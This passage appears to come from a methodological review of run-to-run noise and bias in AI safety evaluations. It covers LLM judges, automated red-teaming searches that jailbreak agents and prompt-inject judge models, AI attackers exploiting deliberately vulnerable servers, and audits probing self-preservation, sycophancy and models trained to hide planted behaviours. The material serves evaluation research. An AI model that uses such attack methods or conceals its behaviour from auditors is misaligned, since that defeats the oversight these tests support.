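In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan estimated how many repeated calls it takes to reach a stable verdict. Two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of answers to general questions, 50 times per pair at temperature 1. Yagubyan then drew smaller sets from the 50 verdicts and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50.

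Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of calls that go against the majority. A 7-to-3 split therefore counts as 30%, while Ayyagari's definition gives 47% for the same split. A single call matched the 50-call majority 86.6% of the time, and the table shows how many calls it took to reach higher match rates.

| Questions | Calls for a 90% match | Calls for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
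| 14 with a flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with a flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

The last row looks the way it does because a majority vote improves slowly when the judge is nearly undecided. If each call has a 40% chance of giving the less likely verdict, the majority of 11 calls gives that verdict 25% of the time, and the majority of 51 calls still gives it 7% of the time.

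Yagubyan recommends at least 10 calls per comparison, 20 for published results and 50 for high-stakes decisions such as releasing a model. Evaluators can use fewer calls by screening all the items with 5 to 10 calls each, then making 20 to 50 calls only for the close ones.

These numbers may be too high for many safety tests. Yagubyan picked pairs of answers similar in quality, ran the judges at temperature 1, and shuffled the order of the two answers between calls. If a judge prefers whichever answer comes first, shuffling makes that preference look like random noise. Answer order can't affect a judge that labels one transcript at a time.

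Ayyagari suggests at least five runs for a published leaderboard but warns that five runs give little information about any one item. If all five verdicts on an item agree, the 95% Wilson interval for the chance of the opposite verdict is still 0% to 43%.

### Repetition sharpens a biased score

More calls bring a verdict closer to the judge's average verdict, which may itself be wrong. The clearest measurements come from essay grading, which is unrelated to safety but has human scores to compare against. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Each model graded every essay at least three times at temperature 0.7. Sunkavalli preregistered the main analyses.

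Random noise was a minor problem. Nine of the judges reached a reliability of 0.8 with one call, and the other three needed two. But the judges differed greatly in how strict they were. Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The usual check, correlation with human scores, was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every judge, so it did not reveal this difference.

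Repeated scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points, averaged across the judges. Averaging ten calls would reduce that to 14 points but leave Sonnet's scores 189 points too low because, as Sunkavalli notes, replication makes a biased estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

Human scores helped more. Sunkavalli used 100 human-graded essays to estimate each judge's average offset, then subtracted it, which reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with the human graders about which essays were better. The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from essay-correction websites that don't document their graders. However, the 219-point gap between the strictest and most lenient judges doesn't depend on those scores.

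A judge can also give the same wrong safety verdict on every run. Weng and colleagues describe a transcript in which an agent correctly refuses a clearly illegal request. The judge rated the agent's behaviour unsafe in all three identical runs. It changed its verdict to safe only when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to a different place in the policy.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, shows how common such errors can be in tests of attacks. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 harmful requests, then collected human labels for 6,642 of the answers and compared them with the verdicts of four widely used safety judges. (The figure of 6,442 given earlier comes from the paper's introduction and is a mistake. The team labelled 2,370 answers itself and hired labellers for the other 4,272.)

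The near-chance accuracy mentioned earlier comes from a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. A different threshold would not have helped much. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the judges, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures measure the judges' accuracy only on answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers restricted the set this way to save labelling effort. It leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. The figures do apply to the answers that determine an attack success rate, since only flagged answers count as successes.

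Repeated calls can make this kind of error worse. If a judge flags a particular harmless answer on 80% of calls, a majority vote over 11 calls will flag it 99% of the time. Adding other judges doesn't reliably fix the problem either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When exactly one of three judges got an answer right, the fourth was right only 34% to 45% of the time. For some of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

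The researchers instead used the human labels to estimate precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and multiplied the attack success rate by it. If the success rate is 80% according to a judge but only 30% of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 24%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had seemed the strongest attack but ranked weakest after this correction. It makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so false alarms accumulate, as Beyer and colleagues warned.

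*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first, which means repeating the attack rather than the judge. If 30% of flagged answers are real successes, five independent ones have an 83% chance of including at least one real success. The true figure is probably lower because answers to the same request often resemble each other, and someone still has to read the answers to find the harmful ones.

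## Automated red-teaming: how many failures are found depends on the run

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually built around a language model, sends the target an input and uses the response to choose the next one. Researchers report the number of failures, or the attack success rate, as evidence about the target or about a new safeguard. Rerunning the attack may change some of the judge's verdicts, but it also changes the attacker's inputs, which usually affects the result more.

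### Why one search differs from the next

Attacks that use fixed inputs can produce the same results on every run. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes a security scanner that ran ten times in each of four scenarios, against static targets that did not call a language model. Within each scenario, the number of problems found in each category was the same in every run. According to the paper, these counts will probably vary once the targets call real language models or another model rewrites the inputs.

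A search is different because each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose an attacker picks a starting point at random and uses the rest of its budget to develop it. If one starting point in five leads to a dozen failures and the others lead to one each, the total depends mostly on which starting point it picks. This dependence on an early random choice is a form of run noise, and it also affects automated auditors, which look for misaligned behaviour.

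Go-Explore, an algorithm first used to play games, illustrates this mechanism. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. At each step it picks one, favouring those it has visited less often, returns to it, and tries random variations on the actions that led there. It adds any new situations it finds to the archive. A situation added early can become the starting point for many later attempts.

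### Five seeds, 0 to 16 findings

In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) used Go-Explore to attack a GPT-4o-mini agent that could use files, email and the web. One question was how the search should decide whether a situation is new. A simple version compared only the names of the tools the agent had used. A detailed version also compared the tools' inputs and outputs and the latest user messages. They ran each version for 90 seconds with each of five seeds and counted findings, meaning episodes in which an automatic detector raised an alert.

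| Seed | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

A researcher who used only seed 42 would conclude that the detailed version produces eight times as many findings as the simple version, but with seed 1337 the simple version produces more. Without seed 42, both versions average 1.75 findings, so the detailed version's whole advantage comes from that one run.

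The counts also suggest that findings come in clusters. If findings were independent, the variance of the counts would be about equal to their average. This holds for the simple version, which has a variance of 1.7. For the detailed version, the variance is about 43, nine times the average, again because of seed 42. Some of the variation may come from the target, which ran at temperature 0.7, rather than the search.

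Bhatt and colleagues observed that the averages seemed to settle after three or four seeds. The evidence is weak, as they acknowledge, because they looked at one set-up and one order of seeds and computed no confidence intervals. Any running average moves less as runs are added, since each new run counts for less. In the order they used, the average for the detailed version went from 16 to 8, 5.7, 5.3 and 4.6. In reverse order it would have gone from 2 to 3, 2.3 and 1.8, seeming to settle at about two, before the last seed raised it to 4.6. With five seeds, the standard error of that average is 2.9 findings. If the true variance is near 43, reducing the standard error to one finding would take about 43 seeds.

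The choice of seed also affects Bhatt and colleagues' other results, because nearly all their other experiments used only seed 42. In one of them, the detailed version's findings fell from 16 to 1 with extra rewards for promising attacks, which they describe as a 94% collapse. But without the rewards, the same version found 0, 1, 4 and 2 with the other seeds, so a result of 1 is ordinary. The rewards may well have done harm, but showing this would require running several seeds with and without them.

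Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of their findings were false positives. The seed comparison covers only findings, so it doesn't show how much the number of verified attacks varies.

### Three runs of 42 attacks

Results can differ between runs for reasons other than noise in the attacker. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested an attacker that converses with its target for up to 15 turns. The study made 42 attacks, trying one harmful goal from each of seven categories on each of six models, and ran the whole set three times with identical settings. A panel of three judge models counted an attack as a full success only if the answer passed every critical item on a checklist.

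The three runs had 28, 29 and 33 full successes, or 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6%. The average is 71.4%. If each attack were an independent trial with a 71.4% chance of success, the standard error of one run's rate would be

√(0.714 × 0.286 / 42) = 0.070,

or about 7 percentage points. The highest of three such runs would exceed the lowest by about 12 points on average, which is almost exactly what happened. So chance in the individual attacks is enough to explain the spread, and there is no need to assume that anything shifted a whole run.

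This doesn't rule out run noise. The three runs used the same 42 combinations of goal and model, and some are surely easier than others. If half of the attacks always succeeded and the rest succeeded 43% of the time, the average would still be 71.4%, but chance would produce a standard deviation of only 5.4 points between runs, compared with the observed 6.3. Three runs are far too few to tell these cases apart, since a 95% interval for the standard deviation would span about 3 to 40 points.

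Changing the definition of success affected the scores more than rerunning did. Under a looser standard that required only one critical item, the three runs scored 100%, 97.6% and 97.6%. The run that scored 100% had the lowest score under the strict standard.

Shen and colleagues took their detailed breakdowns by model and by category from the third run, which had the highest rate of full success. They say so and warn that the breakdowns are descriptive, with at most seven attacks per model. The choice of run also affects a comparison with shortened attacks. When they stopped the attacker one stage early, it had a full success rate of 71.4% in a single run, which equals the average of the three complete runs but is 7 points below the third. Stopping it even earlier cut full success to about 25%, a drop far too large for the choice of run to explain.

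### 400 attacks on one fixed target

A tester can measure how reliable an attacker is by running the attack many times against a fixed target. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models attack a server with three deliberately vulnerable services, 100 times each. Because the target was ordinary software and fixed rules decided whether an attack had worked, nearly all the variation came from the attacking model and the service that ran it.

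| Attacker | No services | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

According to a survey that Erdem cites, most studies of this kind run each model between one and ten times. A single run of GPT-4o-mini would have a roughly even chance of full success. With five runs each, Qwen would do at least as well as GPT-4o-mini about 23% of the time, although Qwen's true rate of full success seems to be less than half of GPT-4o-mini's.

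The attackers also went through the stages of the attack differently from run to run. At temperature 0.3, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of stages in its 100 runs, and Gemini followed 48. Erdem's software sometimes moved a stalled model on to the next stage, so the test harness partly determined these sequences.

An outside event can affect many runs at once. During Claude's test, Anthropic's servers were overloaded and rejected 91 of 1,135 requests, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs. The other 61 all succeeded in full. Claude's 61% success rate has a 95% Wilson interval of 51% to 70%, but this assumes that the runs are independent and that the next hundred will face similar conditions. Without an overload, the rate might be close to 100%.

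An early draft of the paper counted these server errors as safety refusals. Erdem corrected this after reading the complete logs and finding that no refusal had stopped a run. The logs matter because a failed request and a refused one can look the same in a table of results but have opposite implications for safety.

Claude also ran at temperature 1.0 because the software didn't set one, the same omission Tamba found in aisev. Differences between Claude and the other attackers therefore reflect the temperature and the overload as well as the model.

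### Counting a success in any of k tries

Many attacks make several tries at each harmful goal and count the goal as achieved if any try works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this changes the quantity being measured. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

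With p = 0.02, a single try succeeds 2% of the time, and an attacker who makes 50 tries succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. The target is equally safe in both cases. Either figure may be worth knowing, but comparing them doesn't show which attack or target is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in a published study, which reported an 89% success rate for a method that varied the target's sampling settings and 31% for GCG. The first method drew 392 answers for each harmful request and kept the one most likely to count as a success, while GCG got one answer after 500 steps of optimisation. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

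Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition can achieve without any attack method. In an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat had a 31% success rate with one answer each. When they drew 50 answers to each request at temperature 2.0, the rate rose to 83%. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack that gets many tries has to beat plain repetition. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as a question about dating apps, so all these rates are hard to interpret as measures of safety.

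More tries can make the verdict on each goal less repeatable. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.02, two runs with one try per goal would disagree on about 4% of goals. With 50 tries per goal they would disagree on about 46%, because each goal would have a 64% chance of counting as a success. Disagreement becomes rare again only when the number of tries, k, is large enough for nearly every goal to succeed.

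The formula also assumes that every goal has the same p. If instead 2% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 2% whether there is one try or 50. Real tests lie between these extremes. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of AI agents that reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel, two identical runs succeeded on 56 and 52 of 100 cases. With a shared p of 0.54 and independent tries, about 79 cases should have succeeded at least once, but only 63 did. A third try at the remaining cases added one success, and further tries added none.

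Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Its parameter α describes how many goals have a success probability close to zero; the smaller α is, the more of these there are. For large numbers of tries, the share of goals that have resisted every try shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). A tester who has measured the success rate after n tries can therefore estimate the rate after N tries:

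1 − rate(N) ≈ (1 − rate(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack has achieved 60% of its goals after 100 tries and α is 0.4. After 1,000 tries, the share of goals not yet achieved would be 40% × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, for a success rate of 84%. If every goal had the same chance of success on each try, the rate would be over 99.9%. In tests of this method, predictions for 1,000 tries based on the first 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

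They also found that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of tries, k. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another with one try but better with 15. A claim that one attack is stronger than another, or that a safeguard works, therefore needs to include the number of tries.

### Similar counts, different failures

Developers often use red-teaming to find problems they can fix, so it matters which failures a run finds as well as how many. The best measurements of this come from AI agents that look for flaws in ordinary software. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical runs of one such tool reported fairly similar numbers of findings, between 125 and 147 each, but only 56 of the 243 different findings appeared in all ten runs. On average, three runs together covered 76% of the 243, and five covered 86%.

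Some of the tool's findings were false alarms, so more findings don't necessarily mean proportionally more real flaws. Of the findings that rested on several separate judgments within a run, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of those that rested on a single judgment.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) argues that testers should score repeated runs as a single campaign as well as averaging them. An agent with a mediocre score per run may still be useful if each run finds something new. In a separate experiment, however, Bhatt and colleagues ran up to 100 copies of their attacker with different seeds, and no new types of attack appeared after about 20 copies, although the number of verified attacks kept rising, from 10 to 54.

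### An interval that includes the search

A confidence interval for an attack success rate must allow for the chance that another search would have found a better or worse attack. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) shows how to do this. It tests whether a judge model is harder to manipulate when the text it grades arrives as the result of a simulated tool call rather than in an ordinary message.

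For each combination of judge, task and message layout, Gros and Gleave ran 18 independent searches, six with each of three attacker models. Each search had seven rounds. In each round, the attacker proposed a text, and the software measured how often it fooled the judge on 20 items. They then tested the best text from each search on 60 new items. The new items are important because the best of seven scores on the same 20 items is partly due to luck and will overstate how well the text works.

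To get an interval for the difference between two layouts, they used a nested bootstrap, which resamples both the searches and the items:

1. For each attacker model, draw six searches with replacement from the six it ran.
2. Draw 60 items with replacement from the 60 test items, using the same items for both layouts.
3. Compute each drawn search's success rate on the drawn items, average over the 18 searches, and take the difference between the layouts.

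They repeated this 10,000 times. Both layouts use the same items, so an unusually easy item raises both rates and has little effect on the difference between them.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge of mathematics answers, the average attack success rate was 28% for the ordinary message and 60% for the simulated tool call, the opposite of what Gros and Gleave had expected. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 13 to 50 percentage points. Each rate is based on 18 × 60 = 1,080 results. Treating these as independent would have given an interval of about 4 points on either side of the difference, less than a quarter as wide. The success rates of individual searches had standard deviations of 36 and 39 points, so the precision depends far more on the number of searches than on the number of results.

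The interval covers new seeds and new items, but only for the same three attacker models, and results could differ with another attacker. The bootstrap also resamples only six searches per attacker, so it can't account for a rare but very successful search that didn't occur among them.

An average over searches may also be the wrong summary for a determined attacker, who can run many searches and use the best result, so Gros and Gleave report the 75th percentile as well. In another layout with GPT-5.4, where the judge's instructions came in a separate system message, the average success rate was 43%, but the top quarter of searches reached about 90% or more.

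### When a search finds nothing

Some of Gros and Gleave's searches found a very successful attack and others found nothing, against the same judge with the same layout. In the Go-Explore study, neither version found anything with seed 123. A search that finds nothing shows only that one attacker, with one budget and one set of random choices, did not find a failure.

Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an existence proof, where one real example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Once someone has confirmed that the example isn't a judge's mistake, later searches that miss it don't refute it. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) reran a selection of ten successful and ten failed attempts by AI agents to find flaws in business software. Five of the successful attempts failed on the rerun, although the flaws were still there, and all ten failed attempts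 failed again.

Repeated failures provide some evidence that a search is unlikely to succeed. If 18 independent searches all find nothing, the 95% Wilson interval for the chance that one search succeeds is 0% to 18%. If the true chance were 5%, there would still be a 40% chance that all 18 searches fail, while an attacker who ran 50 searches would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures apply only to searches of the same kind and are of little use for predicting how a stronger attacker would do.

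A low success rate can also mean that the attacks were designed for a different target. Gros and Gleave replayed the attacks their searches had found against GPT-5.4-mini after increasing the model's reasoning. For the simulated tool call, the success rate fell from 97% to 27%. The extra reasoning may have made the judge more robust, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. Only new searches against that setting could measure how much protection it gives.

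## Automated behavioural audits that write their own test scenarios

A behavioural audit estimates how often or how severely a model shows some behaviour across many situations, whereas a red-teaming search looks for failures. In recent audit tools, a language model also invents the situations, so both the situations and the audited model's responses can differ between runs.

### What Bloom writes anew on each run

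Anthropic's Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a configuration file that describes one behaviour, such as self-preservation, and may include example transcripts. It then runs four stages, each of which uses a language model.

| Stage | What the model does | What can differ on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Reads the description and examples, then writes an account of the behaviour | The emphasis of the account, which guides the later stages |
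| Ideation | Writes scenarios, including the simulated user and the target's system prompt | Which scenarios the suite contains and how strongly they tempt the target |
| Rollout | Plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the target | Every message, and when the conversation stops |
| Judgment | Scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour | The score |

A rollout is one complete test conversation, and a suite is a set of rollouts. The elicitation rate is the share of rollouts that score at least 7.

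Randomness in the early stages can act as run noise. If the ideation model happens to write mild scenarios, the rate falls for the whole suite, and more rollouts of those scenarios won't correct it. A tester can hold the scenarios fixed by restarting Bloom from saved ones or, in single-turn tests, can tell Bloom to use the same prompts each time.

### Repeating the judge, the scenario and the suite

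To measure how much a judge's scores vary on the same transcript, Gupta and colleagues took 50 transcripts from each of three behaviour tests and had several judge models score every transcript five times. They added unique text to each request so that no server could return a stored reply. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a transcript the same score almost every time. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on self-preservation and when it didn't use extended reasoning.

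GPT-5's scores also varied more for transcripts with higher averages. This is an awkward place for noise, because the threshold is at 7.

A judge can be consistent but inaccurate, so the researchers also compared 11 judges' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions while looking at these two models' mistakes, which probably improved both results.

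Next, they ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave similar results each time, and those with middling averages varied most. The scale explains part of this pattern. Scores can't go below 1 or above 10, so a scenario that averages 1.5 can't have a standard deviation above about 2.1, while one that averages 5.5 can reach 4.5. But a middling average doesn't require a large spread, since a scenario could score 5 or 6 every time. The large spread suggests that small differences in these conversations lead the target to behave very differently.

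Suppose a suite of 100 scenarios has an elicitation rate of 50%. If every scenario has an even chance of reaching a score of 7, rerunning the suite gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If half the scenarios always reach 7 and the rest never do, every rerun gives the same rate. If Bloom instead draws 100 new scenarios independently from the same mix for each run, the standard deviation is 5 points in both cases, because the number of scenarios that always reach 7 in the second case now varies between runs.

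For their published benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, running three suites of 100 rollouts for each model and behaviour. Their error bars show the standard deviation across the three suites, and they describe most of the error bars as small. If the rate is 20% and the 100 rollouts are independent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A much larger spread would suggest that something had raised or lowered the rate across a whole suite.

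In a separate test, they repeated the suites for three behaviours five times each. Results for the self-preservation suite varied most, which they attribute to its longer conversations and its use of GPT-5 as the judge. The suites also tested different target models, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

### What three suites can establish

A standard deviation computed from three values is a rough estimate. If the values follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For example, if three suites give rates of 16%, 20% and 24%, the estimated standard deviation is 4 points, but the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 25 points.

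An error bar of one standard deviation, here 16% to 24%, describes how much single suites differ. It isn't a 95% interval for the average. To get one, the tester divides the standard deviation by √3 and multiplies by 4.30, a factor that replaces 1.96 because the standard deviation itself is so uncertain:

20 ± 4.30 × 4/√3 = 20 ± 9.9.

The interval is therefore about 10% to 30%, which is 2.5 times as wide as the error bar. With three suites, the error bar would contain the true average about 77% of the time.

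A tester could instead pool all 300 rollouts and treat them as independent, which gives 20% plus or minus 4.5 points. This is valid only if the underlying rate is the same in every suite, and three suites are too few to check that.

Large differences can be convincing even with such rough estimates. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show one of ten quirks, then compared them with the same models without the instructions. Over three repetitions, Bloom clearly separated the two for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

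Rankings of similar models are less reliable. In a test of four Claude models for bias in favour of their own work, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three changed considerably with the evaluator's reasoning effort. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.38 across the four effort levels. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

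### Ten runs compared with themselves

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many runs an audit needs. Their tool, SimpleAudit, is meant for organisations that must choose a model without a suitable safety benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency. An auditor model questions the target in a fixed set of scenarios. A judge rates each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and the tool converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

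Gautam and colleagues ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times each and used each scenario's ten-run average as its reference. They then drew 1,000 subsets of the runs at each size from one to nine, and measured how far each scenario's average in a subset was from its reference. For targets with normal safety training, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. For copies of the targets with their refusals disabled, it was below 2 points with three or more runs. The researchers conclude that scores stabilise to within roughly one point by ten runs.

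The 0.9 figure can't support this conclusion, because each subset of nine runs is compared with a reference that includes those same nine runs. If m is the average of all ten runs and x is the score of the run left out, the average of the other nine is (10m − x)/9, which differs from m by (m − x)/9. The typical gap with nine runs is therefore always one ninth of the typical gap with one run, however noisy the tool is. The one-run gap here is 8.3, and 8.3/9 is 0.92.

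This assumes that a subset never contains the same run twice. Gautam and colleagues don't specify how they drew the subsets, but allowing repeats would have left a gap of about 2.8 points at nine runs. Their test of Petri gives nearly the same ratio for a score called "concerning", where the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.04 on a 10-point scale. For another Petri score, the gap fell only from 1.47 to 0.38, which the formula doesn't explain. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, includes a similar curve with the warning that its improvement ends at zero "by construction".

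The gap with one run is more informative. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a typical gap of 8.3 points implies that a scenario's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 11 points. A ten-run average for one scenario then has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over eight scenarios would reduce this to 1.2 points if their errors are independent, but it would not remove a shift that affects every scenario in a run.

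Gautam and colleagues used a larger test, with 36 scenarios, to compare two families of open models, Borealis and Gemma 3, with ten runs each. Borealis scored 42.3 with 12 billion parameters and 43.7 with 27 billion, and the standard deviations of the complete scores between runs were 4.4 and 5.0 points. The standard error of the difference is √((4.4² + 5.0²)/10) = 2.1 points, so the 1.4-point gain is no evidence that the larger model is safer.

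The comparison between families was more robust. Borealis led Gemma by 14.2, 7.0 and 6.0 points at the three larger sizes, but by only 0.8 points at the smallest. If Gemma's scores vary about as much as Borealis's, each of the three larger leads is nearly three standard errors or more.

These results apply to one auditor. Gautam and colleagues found that stronger auditors gave lower scores, and that with GPT-5 as the auditor, the safety-trained models all had similarly low scores. An organisation using that auditor could conclude that its candidate models were equally unsafe.

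### Paired differences in a Petri audit

When two models face the same scenarios, a tester can subtract their scores scenario by scenario and average the differences. This is called pairing. It removes the variation that comes from some scenarios being harder than others for both models. If the scores have standard deviations s_A and s_B and a correlation of r, the variance of one difference is

s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B.

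If both standard deviations are 2 and r = 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 over 1,500 pairs, compared with 0.07 for two unrelated sets of 1,500 scenarios.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used paired differences to test whether removing risky examples from training data improves a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on four versions of a set of 1,000 chat examples, then ran Petri on the four fine-tuned models and the original. GPT-5.5 was both auditor and judge. The audit covered 15 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy, with 100 seed instructions for each and up to 30 turns per conversation. The judge scored each model's behaviour from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was.

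| Training data added | Average score | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 2.82 | – |
| All examples | 2.95 | +0.13 |
| Random half | 3.04 | +0.21 |
| Filtered by a classifier | 2.94 | +0.12 |
| Filtered using forecasts of misbehaviour | 2.91 | +0.09 |

Pairing only partly works in Petri, because the auditor's messages depend on the target's answers. The auditor can normally also rewind a conversation and try another approach, which gives the two audits more chances to diverge. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) turned rewinding off so that each audit produced a single conversation with no branches.

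### Why 1,500 pairs can count as 200

The usual standard error assumes that the 1,500 differences are independent, but they come in 15 groups of 100, called clusters, and differences within a cluster tend to be alike. For example, if extra training makes a model more sycophantic, most of the 100 sycophancy pairs will shift together.

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole failure modes, each with all 100 of its pairs, so its interval includes the variation between failure modes.

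Chen and colleagues found that this made their intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide. With clusters of m equally correlated results, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two results in the same cluster. With m = 100, a correlation of 0.06 to 0.10 is enough to produce the widening they found. The 1,500 pairs then carry about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones.

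With the wider intervals, none of the four trained models differed clearly from the original. The forecast-filtered model scored 0.09 above the original, with an interval from −0.20 to +0.40. It scored 0.12 below the model trained on a random half, with an interval from −0.25 to −0.01. Its differences from the other two trained models, 0.04 and 0.03, were indistinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues therefore claim an advantage only over the model trained on a random half.

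Even this claim is fragile. The interval barely excludes zero, and cluster bootstraps with as few as 15 clusters tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Chen and colleagues also trained only one model on each version of the data. A different random half, or a second training run on the same half, could have produced a different score, and running more Petri conversations with the same models can't measure that variation.

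The wider interval is right for claims about failure modes in general. If a claim covers only these 15, the failure modes don't need to be resampled and a narrower interval is enough, though its width should still reflect the sampling of seed instructions within each failure mode.

In 10-turn audits, the model trained on all the examples scored 0.26 above the original and the forecast-filtered one 0.31 above, so the filtering showed no benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that short conversations may rarely put enough pressure on a model to expose its tendencies. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the filtered model's 0.04-point advantage over the unfiltered one at 30 turns was already indistinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues also caution that the 10-turn audits did not cover all the models equally.

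Clusters also matter for Petri's standard results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model on 181 seed instructions, once with each of two auditors, and three judges scored every transcript. Each model therefore has 1,086 scores but only 181 clusters, one per seed instruction. Because no auditor repeated a seed instruction with the same model, these data can't separate the effect of changing the auditor from run-to-run variation with the same auditor.

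Changing what the auditor knows may also change the result. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers gave Petri's auditor a codebase to draw on, and in some cases the auditor then elicited less bad behaviour from the target. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour had no convincing benefit. Neither addition had a consistent effect, and the researchers call for more study of how much audit results vary.

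### Looking for a planted behaviour

In most audits, nobody knows the correct answer, so a tester can measure whether two runs agree but not how often a run misses something. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, to have hidden behaviours that are known in advance. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was further trained not to admit it.

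An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model until the agent has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the model's planted behaviour. The audit succeeds if a judge decides that any guess matches it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, but the rate depended heavily on the behaviour. It succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on the four models trained to care strongly about animal welfare and in 17 of 64 on models trained to defer to users who are wrong.

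One run per tool would often fail to show which tool is better. On one model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. If those are the true success rates and the agent is run once with each set of tools, there is a 47% chance that only the run with the autoencoder succeeds and a 47% chance that both runs fail.

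Sixteen runs per model still leave uncertainty about other behaviours. When the agent could read Petri transcripts of the target, its overall success rate was 30.9%, which was 4.6 points lower than without them. With the transcripts, its successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs on the models that defer to users, but fell from 60 to 37 out of 64 on the animal welfare models. Without the animal welfare models, the average disadvantage would shrink to 2.2 points. The result therefore depends on which 14 behaviours the benchmark includes, and more runs on the same models wouldn't change that.

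Combining several runs can find more than a single run. If each run has a 27% chance of success, as with the models that defer to users, five independent runs have a 79% chance of at least one success. But five runs also produce 50 guesses, and in a real audit someone has to work out which ones are right.

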